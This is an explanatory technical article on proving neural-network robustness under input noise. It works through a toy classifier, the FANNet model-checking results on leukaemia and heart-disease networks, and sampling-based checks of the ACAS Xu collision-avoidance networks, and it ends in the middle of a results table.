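# Verifying Neural Networks Under Large Input Noise, and What to Assume When the Noise Tolerance Is Unknown

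## What a verifier is asked, and how noise enters the question

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on a whole set of inputs. Testing counts mistakes on a finite list of recorded examples, while a proof covers all of the infinitely many inputs in a stated region. Engineers want such proofs mainly for networks in aircraft, vehicles and medical devices, because a network that scores well on a test set can still change its answer when a sensor reading shifts slightly. A verifier is a program that searches for such a proof, most often to determine whether a given amount of input noise can change the network's answer.

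A verifier can usually handle small amounts of noise. The problem gets harder as the noise grows, and at some point the verifier may run out of time or memory before it reaches an answer. The largest amount of noise the network can withstand then remains unknown, and anyone who needs a figure has to decide what to assume.

### A small classifier

A classifier takes a list of numbers, its features, and returns one of several classes. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, work through one that is small enough to check by hand. It has two features, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden neurons. One neuron computes x₁ + x₂ and the other x₁ − x₂. Each then applies the ReLU function (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Call the two results a and b. The network computes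 a score for each class, and the higher score wins:

- score of class 0 = a + b + 0.5
- score of class 1 = 2a − b − 1

For the input (0.3, 0.4) the neurons compute 0.7 and −0.1, so a is 0.7 and b is 0. The scores are 1.2 and 0.4, so the network outputs class 0.

Now suppose that each feature may be off by as much as r. The robustness question for a recorded input x, the seed input, is this:

*For every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ r in each feature i, is the class of x′ the class of x?*

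With r = 0.3, x₁ can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.6 and x₂ anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7. Testing can't cover every point in that square, so we use algebra. Class 0 leads class 1 by 1.5 − a + 2b. Within the square, a is at most 1.3 and b is at least 0, so the lead is always at least 0.2 and the answer to the question is yes. At r = 0.4, the two classes tie at the corner (0.7, 0.8), and class 1 wins just beyond it.

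### Noise tolerance

The noise tolerance of the seed input is the largest r for which the answer is yes. For (0.3, 0.4), the limit is 0.4. A larger region contains every smaller one, so a proof at one noise level also holds at all lower levels, and a counterexample at one level is also a counterexample at all higher levels. An analyst who cannot find the exact tolerance may therefore still be able to bound it between two values.

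A network's tolerance is the smallest tolerance among the test inputs that it classifies correctly. If there were three such inputs, and they withstood noise of up to 30%, 22% and 4%, the network's tolerance would be 4%. Retraining that raised the 30% to 60% would not change this figure, but deleting the weakest input from the test set would raise it to 22%. Retraining that made the network misclassify the weakest input even without noise would also raise the figure, even though the network would be worse, because that input would no longer count. If a verifier found the tolerances of the two stronger inputs but never finished on the weakest, we would know only that the network's tolerance is at most 22%.

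Real networks show the same spread. *FANNet* (Naseer, Minhas and colleagues, 2019) measured the tolerance of a small leukaemia classifier by reducing a large noise range until a model checker, a program that searches every state of a formal model, found no more misclassifications. The resulting tolerance was ±11%. Some inputs withstood noise of 50%, but the overall tolerance was lower because a few inputs lay close to the boundary between the classes.

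Those percentages describe relative noise, which lets each feature move by a share of its own value. The r of the small classifier describes absolute noise, which lets every feature move the same distance. Image benchmarks mostly use absolute noise. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes networks for which each pixel may shift by up to 8/255, or eight steps on the usual brightness scale. No single factor converts one kind of noise into the other. On the small classifier, the input that withstands absolute noise of just under 0.4 withstands relative noise of about 114%. A feature whose value is zero receives no relative noise. Relative noise also depends on where a scale puts its zero. For example, 10% of 20 degrees Celsius is 2 degrees, while 10% of the same temperature in kelvin is about 29. A tolerance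 quoted as a percentage therefore means little without the units of the features. Naseer and colleagues allowed only whole percentages, so their ±11% is an estimate under that assumption.

### Proof, counterexample, timeout

Most verifiers check robustness by searching the region for an input that the network classifies differently from the seed. Ladner and colleagues explain that the specification each tool receives in the annual competition describes such a counterexample. SAT (satisfiable) therefore means that the tool has found a counterexample and the network is not robust in that region. UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that none exists and the network is robust there. This confuses many newcomers, who expect SAT to be the good result.

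In the standard definition, which *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) also uses, a verifier is sound if no counterexample exists in the region whenever it reports the property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question with either a proof or a real counterexample. A verifier can be sound without being complete. For example, the method in the monograph by Singh and colleagues that needs the least computation tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Applied to the small classifier at r = 0.3, it finds that class 0 scores at least 0.6 and class 1 at most 1.6. These ranges overlap, so it returns "unknown", although the property is true. The two extremes cannot occur together, because both scores depend on the same a, but the method does not track that dependence. A method that does track it needs more computation and proves that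 class 0 leads by at least 0.11. The simpler method can prove the property at r = 0.1, where it finds that class 0 scores at least 1.0 and class 1 at most 0.8, but not at r = 0.3, even though the property is true at both noise levels.

A complete verifier can always avoid "unknown" only if it has enough time. In practice there is always a time limit, and a timeout leaves open whether the network is robust on that input. Ladner and colleagues describe a trial in which the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers and timed out on 2,994. Two of the classifiers were tested with noise of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The tool proved robustness for 66.04% of the test images on the narrower network and timed out on 6.58%. On a wider version it proved 60.28% and timed out on 14.33%. The share of robust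 images is therefore between 66.04% and 72.62% for the narrower network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider one. Because these ranges overlap, the wider network could be the more robust of the two, even though the tool proved robustness for fewer of its images.

A long search that finds no counterexample is at most weak evidence that none exists. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 networks to contain 206 planted counterexamples, and kept only the counterexamples that strong adversarial attacks, the search methods people normally use to find counterexamples quickly, failed to find. These networks are artificial, and counterexamples in ordinary ones may be easier to find.

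### A wrong proof and a wrong region

A verification result can mislead because the proof is wrong and the region reported as safe contains a counterexample. A bug in the code can cause this error even when the method is sound on paper. Zhou and colleagues recount that in the 2023 competition, Marabou reported 100% of a set of image questions as proved, but the results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver it relied on. Zhou and colleagues then planted counterexamples of their own, which exposed bugs in the well-established verifiers Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN.

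False proofs are harder to catch than false counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but a bare "UNSAT" can't be checked this way. The competition's scoring reflects this danger by deducting 150 points for an incorrect result, while a correct answer earns 10 and a timeout earns none. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample for the winning tool, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate, an early implementation still under development. Rounding is a problem even for a bug-free tool, because many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic while the network runs on finite-precision arithmetic. The two calculations can place an input very close to the boundary between two classes on different sides of it.

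A correct proof can also mislead if the inputs that the network meets in use lie outside the region the verifier checked. If an engineer proves a network robust to ±5% noise and the sensor drifts by 15%, the theorem is still true but does not cover the drifted readings. The region may also allow for the wrong kind of change. A handwritten digit that leans to one side differs greatly from the upright version at many pixels, so a narrow range around each pixel of the upright digit does not contain it. One benchmark that Ladner and colleagues list therefore uses a second network to generate leaning versions of a digit, and the verifier checks the classifier on everything that this generator produces within set limits. The usefulness of the proof then depends on how well the generator imitates real handwriting.

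Better solvers and independently checkable proofs help with wrong proofs but not with a wrong input region, because a person chooses the region before the verifier starts. For example, *UnbiasedNets* (Naseer, Prabakaran and colleagues, 2023) sets an unknown tolerance to zero and takes the feature ranges seen in the data as input limits. Singh and colleagues recommend monitoring a deployed network's inputs for departures from the training data, and writing new specifications when these appear.

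### What NP-hardness implies

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every instance of it would also yield fast methods for a huge family of other problems, for which nobody has found one. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance's size. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) stated in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is among the hardest problems in this family, but their proof had gaps. Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired them in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* and also showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

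Verification is difficult because each ReLU can be either on, passing its value through, or off, outputting zero. Once every ReLU has a fixed setting, the network is a linear function and standard methods can verify it quickly. A ReLU that could be on or off, depending on the noise, is called unstable, and with n unstable ReLUs there may be 2ⁿ combinations to consider. The amount of noise determines how many are unstable. In the small classifier, neither ReLU is unstable when the noise is below 0.05, one is between 0.05 and 0.35, and both are above 0.35. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks (2019)* concerns a different property, but makes a related argument from experiments on census data that the size of the input space affects how much computation the analysis takes more than the size of the network does.

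NP-hardness concerns the worst case: unless P = NP, no sound and complete verifier is fast on every network. A particular network may still be easy to verify. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified have 300 ReLUs each, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, yet their tool proved several properties because it could ignore most of the ReLUs during the search. Hard cases are not limited to networks with unusually neat weights. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved that worst-case hardness survives small random changes to every weight, under a standard assumption of complexity theory. He states that this does not make typical trained networks hard to verify. NP-hardness alone therefore doesn't explain why a verifier timed out on a given network, and another tool might answer the same question in seconds.

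One stronger claim about hardness rested on a hypothesis that has recently been refuted. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) considered the method of going through every linear piece of the network, which takes a manageable amount of time when the number of inputs and layers is small and fixed. It showed that no method could do essentially better if the Exponential Time Hypothesis held, meaning that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis, the latter in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Verification is still NP-hard, and Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that results that relied on the hypothesis are not necessarily false. The refutation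 also doesn't make verifiers faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that would fit in a computer.

An analyst facing large noise may thus get a proof at some low noise level, a counterexample at some high level and timeouts in between, or only timeouts. The network has a noise tolerance, but nobody has been able to compute it, so the analyst has to decide what can be claimed without knowing it.

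## Leukaemia and heart-disease classifiers: how enumerated noise fills a formal model

FANNet (Formal Analysis of Neural Networks), the tool that measured the ±11% noise tolerance of a leukaemia classifier, uses a formal model, which is a searchable mathematical description of the network, its inputs and the noise. The model has separate entries for every noise pattern the analyst wants to consider, and its size follows a formula that can be worked out by hand. This makes it possible to see why a problem is too large for FANNet to finish in time, which is usually hard with other verifiers. FANNet+, its successor, describes the same noise without listing every pattern and runs up to 8,000 times faster.

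### A network that reads five genes

Acute leukaemia has two main types, lymphoblastic (ALL) and myeloid (AML). A dataset from 1999 records 7,129 genetic measurements for each of 72 samples, 38 for training and 34 for testing. *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation* (Naseer, Hasan and Shafique, 2023) describes a classifier that uses only five of those measurements. A statistical filter selected the five genes that carry the most information about the type of leukaemia and overlap least with one another. The network has one hidden layer of 20 ReLU neurons and two outputs. It correctly classifies all the training samples and 32 of the 34 test samples. Those 32 test samples are the seed inputs.

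The network is tiny, but its exact size is unclear. The paper gives 141 parameters, while the same researchers' code page, *Optimized SMT-based model checking for trained DNN analysis*, gives 160. The larger figure better fits the paper's statement that its biggest network, with 13,305 parameters, is about 80 times as large as this one.

*Establishing Formal Behavioral Guarantees for Trained Neural Networks* (Naseer, 2025) describes how FANNet works. The tool first runs its formal model on the test inputs without noise and compares the resulting classes with the known ones, because a proof about a faulty copy of the network would be worthless. It then takes one seed and a noise range, say ±11%. For each gene, the model checker picks a whole percentage between −11 and +11 and changes the raw measurement by that amount. The model rescales the five changed measurements with the mean and standard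 deviation of the training data, then computes the class.

Each such choice of five percentages is a noise pattern. If some pattern changes the class, the checker returns that pattern as a counterexample. The tool can then add a condition that rules the pattern out and run the checker again to look for another. If no pattern changes the class, the seed withstands that range of noise.

### States, transitions and labels

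A model checker searches a Kripke structure, which is a graph of states, one or more of them marked as initial. Transitions connect each state to the states that can follow it, and each state is labelled with the facts that hold in it.

Naseer illustrates FANNet's version with a network that has two inputs and two classes, where the noise adds either 0 or 1 to each input. There are four noise patterns: no change, a change to one input, a change to the other, and a change to both. Each pattern could in principle lead to either class, so the structure has a single initial state plus 4 × 2 = 8 states, each labelled with its class, for a total of 9.

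The initial state has a transition to each of the other 8. Each of those 8 has a transition to all 8, itself included, because the model allows for the network moving from any of these states to any other. That gives 8 + 64 = 72 transitions. With n noise patterns and C classes, the same reasoning gives:

- states = 1 + nC
- transitions = nC + (nC)² = nC(nC + 1)

The formula counts some states that the network cannot reach. A trained network assigns each pattern exactly one class, so with two classes only 4 of the 8 states can occur. The checker identifies those 4 by calculating the network's output for each pattern.

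The hidden neurons do not appear in the structure. FANNet skips the intermediate steps of the calculation because the labels do not change until the network produces a class. A network with a thousand times as many neurons would therefore have the same number of states if it had the same classes and noise. Every answer is one step from the initial state, so the checker needs to examine only paths of two states. If it finds no violation there, none exists for any pattern in the model.

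### How the count grows

If the noise can be any whole percentage from −r to +r, each gene has 2r + 1 possible changes, so five genes have n = (2r + 1)⁵ possible noise patterns. The table lists these counts with the robustness results that Naseer and colleagues report for the 32 seeds.

| Noise range | Noise patterns | States | Seeds with a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1% | 243 | 487 | 0 |
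| ±11% | 6,436,343 | 12,872,687 | 0 |
| ±20% | 115,856,201 | 231,712,403 | 3 |
| ±30% | 844,596,301 | 1,689,192,603 | 5 |
| ±40% | 3,486,784,401 | 6,973,568,803 | 8 |

The number of transitions is roughly the square of the number of states. There are 236,682 transitions at 1% noise, about 166 trillion at 11% and about 49 quintillion at 40%.

With five noisy genes, the number of states is a polynomial of degree five in the noise range r, so doubling r multiplies the number by at most 2⁵ = 32. Going from 20% to 40% multiplies it by about 30. Naseer and colleagues use the word "exponentially" loosely when they describe this growth. Under exponential growth, each extra percentage point would multiply the number of states by the same factor. Here the factor shrinks as the range widens, from almost 13 between 1% and 2% to about 1.13 between 39% and 40%.

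The number of noise patterns grows exponentially with the number of noisy features. At 11% noise, each additional gene multiplies it by 23. If the classifier read all 7,129 genes, the number of patterns would have 9,708 digits at 11% noise and 3,402 digits even at 1%. Narrowing the noise range would still leave too many patterns to enumerate, so using only five genes did more to make FANNet usable on this dataset than any limit on the noise could have.

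### The patients behind the 11%

Only a few of the 32 seeds determine the network's tolerance. Three have a counterexample at 20%, while 24 withstand every whole-percent pattern up to 40%. A seed that fails at 12% also fails at 20%, so at least one of those three limits the network's tolerance to 11%.

The errors also run mostly in one direction. In FANNet's results, noise turned AML into ALL and never the reverse. About 70% of the training samples were ALL, and Naseer and colleagues think this imbalance is the likely cause. The tolerance of 11% is thus mainly a fact about the rarer disease. The explanation is plausible, but a single network trained on 38 samples can't establish it. (UnbiasedNets later retrained classifiers on rebalanced versions of the same data.)

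A longer search contradicted another of FANNet's findings. None of FANNet's counterexamples had positive noise on the fifth gene, which suggested that the network was insensitive to an increase in that measurement. FANNet+ collected many more counterexamples at 40% noise, and a few of them did include positive noise on that gene. FANNet's list was only a sample of the counterexamples, so it could not establish that the network was insensitive to such an increase. The tolerance figure does not have this weakness, because the checker finished its search at 11% noise for every seed.

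This result rests on only 32 people. If they were a random sample of all the patients whom the network classifies correctly, finding no failures among them would still be compatible, at the 95% level, with about 9% of such patients having a tolerance below 11%.

### A heart-disease network with a tolerance under 1%

The second classifier predicts whether a patient's blood vessels are narrowing. Its dataset has 13 attributes per patient, with 261 patients for training and 42 for testing. About 55% of the training patients have narrowed vessels. The network has three hidden layers, 40 ReLU neurons and 622 parameters. It correctly classifies 90% of the training patients and 86% of the test patients, which leaves 36 seeds.

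Naseer and colleagues applied noise only to the four continuous attributes, reasoning that noise is more likely to affect a measurement than a category. This keeps the model small, since four noisy features at 10% noise give 21⁴ = 194,481 patterns, whereas thirteen would give about 150 quadrillion. But the results don't cover errors in the other nine attributes, such as a clerk ticking the wrong box.

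This network was much more fragile than the leukaemia classifier. Of the 36 seeds, 5 had a counterexample at 2% noise, 8 at 5%, 10 at 8% and 13 at 10%. The network's tolerance is under 1%, since the tool found a counterexample even at the smallest noise it could represent. The other 23 patients withstood every whole-percent noise pattern up to 10%. Noise changed answers in both directions here, although false alarms were more common than missed cases.

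For this network, the published run times make it possible to see what the growing model costs. Naseer and colleagues give the average time that FANNet needed for seeds that withstood the noise:

| Noise range | Noise patterns | States | FANNet | FANNet+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1% | 81 | 163 | 430 s | about 3.4 s |
| ±2% | 625 | 1,251 | 13,770 s | about 4 s |
| ±10% | 194,481 | 388,963 | 87,800 s | about 15 s |

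The last FANNet figure is a little over 24 hours, for one patient and one noise level.

### Why not try every pattern?

These times are surprisingly long for the amount of arithmetic involved. At 1% noise there are only 81 patterns, and an ordinary computer can run a 622-parameter network 81 times in a small fraction of a second, yet FANNet took seven minutes. Even the 194,481 patterns at 10% noise require little more than a hundred million multiplications, which a computer can do in about a second.

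Because the list of patterns is finite, testing the network on every one of them proves how it behaves on those patterns. Naseer and colleagues compared this exhaustive testing with FANNet on the leukaemia network, for noise of up to 7%, using a MATLAB program that went through all the combinations. The program was considerably faster than FANNet, but its time and memory use grew more quickly with the noise. They conclude that the strength of model checking is more apparent on larger networks.

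The comparison doesn't support that conclusion very well, because it varied the noise but not the network. The program also used much of its memory on a table of every combination, built before it started, which a program that generated one pattern at a time would not need. At 11% noise, checking all 32 leukaemia seeds takes about 206 million runs of the network, or about 29 billion multiplications, which one processor can do in minutes. At 40%, the same job would take perhaps a few hours. For networks this small, the obstacle was how FANNet posed the problem. The number of patterns would have become prohibitive only with more noisy features.

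The number of states is also a poor guide to FANNet's own run time, which does not grow as it would if the program visited every state in turn. On the heart-disease network, raising the noise from 2% to 10% multiplied the states by 311 but the time by only about 6. The leukaemia network has at least 12.9 million states at noise of 11% or more, over 30 times as many as the heart-disease network has at 10%. Yet the longest average time Naseer reports for it, at noise between 11% and 15%, is about 2.4 hours, a tenth of the heart-disease network's time.

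Descriptions of FANNet appear to contradict each other about what kind of tool it is. An explicit-state model checker visits and stores states one by one, while a symbolic model checker uses formulas to describe large sets of states at once. Naseer ran FANNet on nuXmv, which its developers describe as a symbolic model checker. But the 2023 paper describes FANNet as explicit-state model checking, and the paper's workshop version also calls it SAT-based.

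Most likely, "explicit" describes the model and "symbolic" describes the program that searches it. FANNet wrote out the possible noise values in the model, and nuXmv then handled the result with formulas. If so, the formula 1 + nC correctly describes how the graph grows, but it does not give the number of items the checker held in memory or the time it took. The timings fit this reading but do not prove it, because the two networks also differ in size and depth.

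### Writing the noise as a constraint

FANNet+ uses the same checker but adds a noise variable with an unspecified value to each input instead of listing the noise patterns. The structure needs only an initial state and one state for each class, so a classifier with C classes has 1 + C states and C(C + 1) transitions. For two classes, that is 3 states and 6 transitions, regardless of the noise range or the number of noisy features. A classifier with more classes can also be modelled with 3 states if the model records only whether the answer is correct.

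The noise limit has to go somewhere, and it moves into the property that the checker tests. FANNet's property was simply that the output is always the correct class. In FANNet+ it becomes:

*Either the output is always the correct class, or the noise at some point exceeds its limit.*

A run in which the noise exceeds the limit satisfies the second half of the property, so the checker does not report it. Only a wrong answer produced by noise within the limit violates the property.

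This reduction merges all states that have the same label. Naseer and colleagues state the merging rule as a conjecture, without proof. The rule would be unsafe in general, because two states with the same label can lead to different states, and merging them would then create paths that did not exist. It is harmless in FANNet because every state after the initial one has transitions to all the others, so states with the same label also lead to the same states. Naseer adds that the model still contains the exact network, so every counterexample FANNet+ finds is real.

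FANNet and FANNet+ gave the same answers on both medical networks. On the leukaemia network, FANNet+ cut the time from about 2.4 hours to under a second, which is the source of the factor of 8,000. On the heart-disease network at 10% noise, it cut the time by a factor of almost 6,000. Its speed also let it find more counterexamples on that network: between 100 and 2,181 in five minutes, depending on the noise, compared with between 15 and 117 for FANNet. However, these speedups are relative to FANNet, which was slower in the leukaemia experiment than trying every pattern.

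The checker must still decide whether any noise within the limit makes the network answer wrongly, now by reasoning about the network's equations. As in the previous section, every unstable ReLU doubles the number of combinations that may need checking. The leukaemia network has 20 ReLUs and so at most about a million combinations, while the heart-disease network has 40 and up to 1.1 trillion. These maximums don't depend on the noise range, but wider noise makes more of the ReLUs unstable, so FANNet+ took about four times as long at 10% noise as at 1%, even though the graph had 3 states in both cases.

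The number of states therefore no longer measures how hard the problem is. Naseer and colleagues acknowledge that the new property is more complex to check and may become too large for the checker when the input domain is very large. For the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, they split the domain into pieces instead.

### Between the whole percentages

FANNet's guarantee covers only a grid of separate points, not the space between them. A real measurement can be off by 7.2%, but FANNet checks only 7% and 8%. The gaps are not small in the original units, because the raw gene measurements run from hundreds to thousands. For a reading of 5,000, one step is 50 units.

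The small classifier from the previous section shows how a counterexample can fall into such a gap. It puts the seed (0.7, 0.67) in class 0. With relative noise of up to 12%, each feature has 25 possible changes, which gives 625 patterns, and the network outputs class 0 for all of them. But raising x₁ by 7.2% and x₂ by 12% makes both features 0.7504, so a is 1.5008 and b is 0. Class 0 then scores 2.0008 and class 1 scores 2.0016, so the network outputs class 1.

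A search in whole-percent steps misses the class 1 region because only the tip of the region's corner lies inside the square of allowed noise. At the top edge of the square, the network outputs class 1 only when x₁ is between 0.7496 and 0.7512. The nearest grid values, 0.749 and 0.756, fall on either side of that interval. The search would therefore report a tolerance of 12%, while the true limit is about 11.94%.

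The error is tiny in this example, but the grid result does not limit how large it could be. A network can misclassify a thin region of inputs that passes between grid points and comes much closer to the seed. To rule that out, an analyst would also have to show that the scores cannot change enough between neighbouring grid points to alter the predicted class.

A counterexample on the grid is a real input with noise inside the stated range, so it is valid whether or not fractional noise is allowed. For the leukaemia network, the failure at 12% therefore proves that the tolerance is below 12%. The absence of failures at 11% shows only that the network withstands whole-percent patterns at that level, and a fractional pattern below 12% could still cause a misclassification. The heart-disease network's tolerance of "under 1%" is also a firm result, because it comes from a counterexample.

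A finer grid narrows the gaps between noise values, but some gaps remain however small the steps, and the number of patterns grows quickly. At 11% noise, the five genes have about 185 million patterns with half-percent steps, 29 times as many as before, and about 527 billion with steps of a tenth of a percent.

Writing noise as a constraint makes it possible to cover fractional noise values, because a condition such as "the noise is at most 11%" applies to fractions too. The proof covers them only if the analyst declares the noise as a real number. If they declare it as a whole number, the checker searches the same grid as before. The agreement between FANNet and FANNet+ does not show which kind of search took place, since the two kinds would give different answers only if a counterexample lay between grid points.

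Relative noise leaves out other inputs, however fine the grid. As the previous section noted, a reading of zero stays at zero, so the guarantee covers no error in that reading. The number of states does not reflect this gap. If one of a heart patient's four noisy readings is zero, the model at 10% noise still lists 194,481 patterns, but they produce only 9,261 different inputs, each of them 21 times.

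Low readings have a milder version of the same problem. At 11% noise, a gene reading of 10,000 may move by 1,100 units and a reading of 100 by only 11. If the instrument can be off by 50 units at any level, the check covers far more noise than necessary for the high reading and far too little for the low one.

Naseer later tested the leukaemia data with absolute noise as well, applied after the readings had been scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The tests used a version of FANNet that calculates probabilities, introduced in *A Formal Approach to Identifying the Impact of Noise on Neural Networks* (Bhatti, Naseer and colleagues, 2022). The tolerance was below 0.01, the smallest step tested, under absolute noise, and again 11% under relative noise. Naseer argues that relative noise is more realistic, because the same step of 0.01 can be a trivial change for one gene and an implausibly large one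 for another. This argument holds for instruments whose error grows with the reading. For an instrument with a fixed error, the 11% figure gives little assurance, and the result under absolute noise is the more relevant warning.

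## ACAS Xu: checking a whole input domain by samples, by segments or by proof

Tests of the medical classifiers added noise to recorded patients' data, but some safety questions have no recorded input to start from. An aircraft maker may need to know that a network never gives a certain order in a certain kind of encounter, whatever the exact distances and speeds, so the verifier must cover a wide range of every input. The standard test uses the networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. FANNet could not finish it in 24 hours. FANNet+ replaced the full range with samples and segments, which can reveal violations but cannot prove that there are none. Other verifiers have proved properties over the full range, and the fastest now do so in seconds.

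### Forty-five networks in place of a table

ACAS Xu advises an aircraft how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. According to Katz and colleagues, its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. The 45 neural networks trained to replace the table need less than 3 MB in total. Each network covers one combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time left before the aircraft lose vertical separation. Network 2_3, for example, applies when the previous advisory was "weak left" and 5 seconds remain.

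Each network reads five numbers:

- the distance to the intruder, from 0 to 60,760 feet
- the angle to the intruder, from −π to π radians, where 0 is straight ahead
- the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, from −π to π radians
- the aircraft's own speed, from 100 to 1,200 feet per second
- the intruder's speed, from 0 to 1,200 feet per second

Each ACAS Xu network returns a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The lowest score determines the advisory, unlike in the small classifier of the first section. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and 13,305 parameters.

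Katz and colleagues wrote ten safety properties for these networks. Properties 1 to 4 apply to most or all of the 45:

| Property | Situation | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The intruder is at least 55,948 feet away and flies at no more than 60 ft/s. The aircraft itself flies at 1,145 ft/s or more. | "Clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500. |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | "Clear of conflict" does not have the highest (worst) score. |
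| 3 | The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and approaching. Both aircraft are fast. | "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest (best) score. |
| 4 | The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead, flying the same way but more slowly. | "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest (best) score. |

A network that violates a property is not necessarily faulty. Katz and colleagues found that property 2 failed on 35 of the 36 networks they tested, but these violations were later judged acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may keep advising one even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues also excluded networks 1_7, 1_8 and 1_9 from properties 3 and 4. These networks are used when the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and at least a minute remains before the aircraft lose vertical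 separation, so advising no turn may well be reasonable.

### Coarse or unrestricted bounds

An analyst who doesn't know the noise tolerance must set the input limits another way. One option is to allow every legal value of every input, as Property 7 does. It requires that network 1_9 never advise a strong turn, at any distance, angle or speed. A proof would cover every legal input, but Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, timed out on this property.

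Coarse bounds are narrower limits that the analyst can set without computing a tolerance. Property 1 applies them to three inputs and leaves both angles unrestricted. The resulting five-dimensional box takes up only about 0.02% of the legal domain by volume. Even so, Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove the property on 41 networks, and it timed out on the other four.

Legal ranges can also include situations that hardly ever occur. In property 1, the aircraft flies faster than the speed of sound at sea level, while the intruder moves at no more than about 41 miles per hour. A proof for this box is valid but of little use to the operator of a slow drone. Limits taken from recorded data, such as the feature ranges that UnbiasedNets uses, would be closer to actual use but would leave out situations that nobody has recorded.

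Unrestricted bounds also require a property that makes sense across the whole domain. Robustness around a seed is not such a property, because the correct answer changes across the domain. Engineers can say which advice from ACAS Xu would be wrong in a given kind of encounter, but nobody can say which class the leukaemia classifier should assign to an arbitrary set of five gene readings.

Katz and colleagues suggest a way around this called global robustness. The verifier examines two copies of the network and checks that any two inputs within a small distance of each other produce similar scores. This check doesn't require a known correct answer, but it doubles the number of ReLUs and has to cover the whole domain. They could prove global robustness only for small networks.

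### Property 1 at 49 points

These ranges are too wide for FANNet to enumerate. With steps of one foot, one foot per second and a hundredth of a radian, property 1 has about 6.5 trillion input combinations. The symbolic approach of FANNet+ can also fail on a domain this large.

Naseer and colleagues therefore tried coarse sampling first. They chose a step size for each input and checked only the values at those steps. They do not give the number of points, but it follows from the step sizes and the ranges, if sampling starts at the lower end of each range:

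| Input | Range in property 1 | Step | Values tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 55,948 to 60,760 ft | 10,000 ft | 1 |
| Angle to the intruder | −3.14 to 3.14 | 1 | 7 |
| Intruder's heading | −3.14 to 3.14 | 1 | 7 |
| Own speed | 1,145 to 1,200 ft/s | 500 ft/s | 1 |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 60 ft/s | 500 ft/s | 1 |

This gives 7 × 7 = 49 points per network. For three of the inputs, the distance and both speeds, the step is wider than the range, so their values never change. Property 2 has the same ranges and steps, so it has the same 49 points. Property 4 has only two points. By comparison, Katz and colleagues considered 1.5 million simulated encounters in an earlier test of the system insufficient to prove the absence of faults.

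The step of 10⁻⁹ that Naseer and colleagues list for every input in property 3 is probably a misprint. It would give about 8 × 10⁴⁹ points, yet they report that each check took a few seconds. A grid that fine would also almost certainly have revealed the violations that they later found on three networks.

Coarse sampling found no violation of any of the four properties. Naseer and colleagues explain that the method suits only properties that fail over a large part of the domain, and that these four do not. But in their own comparison, Reluplex found violations of property 2 on 40 of the 45 networks. The sampling never varied three of the five inputs, so it could easily have missed even large regions of violations.

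### Random input segmentation

Their second method lets one input vary freely and fixes the others at random values. For property 1 it works as follows:

1. Divide the range of each input into equal segments: three for the distance, four for each angle and two for each speed.
2. Choose one input to vary over its whole range, for example the distance.
3. Choose a segment for each of the other four inputs and draw one random value from it.
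4. Have the model checker search for a value of the free input that violates the property in combination with the four fixed values.
5. If it finds one, stop and report the violation. Otherwise, repeat steps 3 and 4 with the next combination of segments.
6. When all the combinations are finished, choose another input to vary and start again from step 2.

Each search covers one straight line through the box, parallel to one of its edges. The distance varies along 64 of these lines, one for each combination of segments for the other four inputs (4 × 4 × 2 × 2). The two angles add 48 lines each and the two speeds add 96 each, for a total of 352. The searches are independent, so many processors can share them.

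Checking 352 lines is a good way to find large regions of violations but is likely to miss small ones, because the lines fill none of the volume of a five-dimensional box. Suppose the violations occupy a region that spans a tenth of each input's range. A random point has a 1 in 100,000 chance of landing in it, and a random line has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing it. The chance that at least one of the 352 lines crosses it is at most 3.5%. If the region spanned half of each range, about 22 of the lines would cross it on average.

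### What the lines found

Naseer and colleagues ran FANNet+, Reluplex and Marabou on all 45 networks, with a time limit of two hours. Reluplex and Marabou ran inside a virtual machine, and the aim was to compare answers, not speed. Counting the entries in their results gives:

| Property | Reluplex | Marabou | FANNet+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 proved, 24 timeouts | 28 proved, 17 timeouts | 45 timeouts |
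| 2 | 2 proved, 40 violated, 3 timeouts | 1 proved, 34 violated, 10 timeouts | 34 violated, 11 timeouts |
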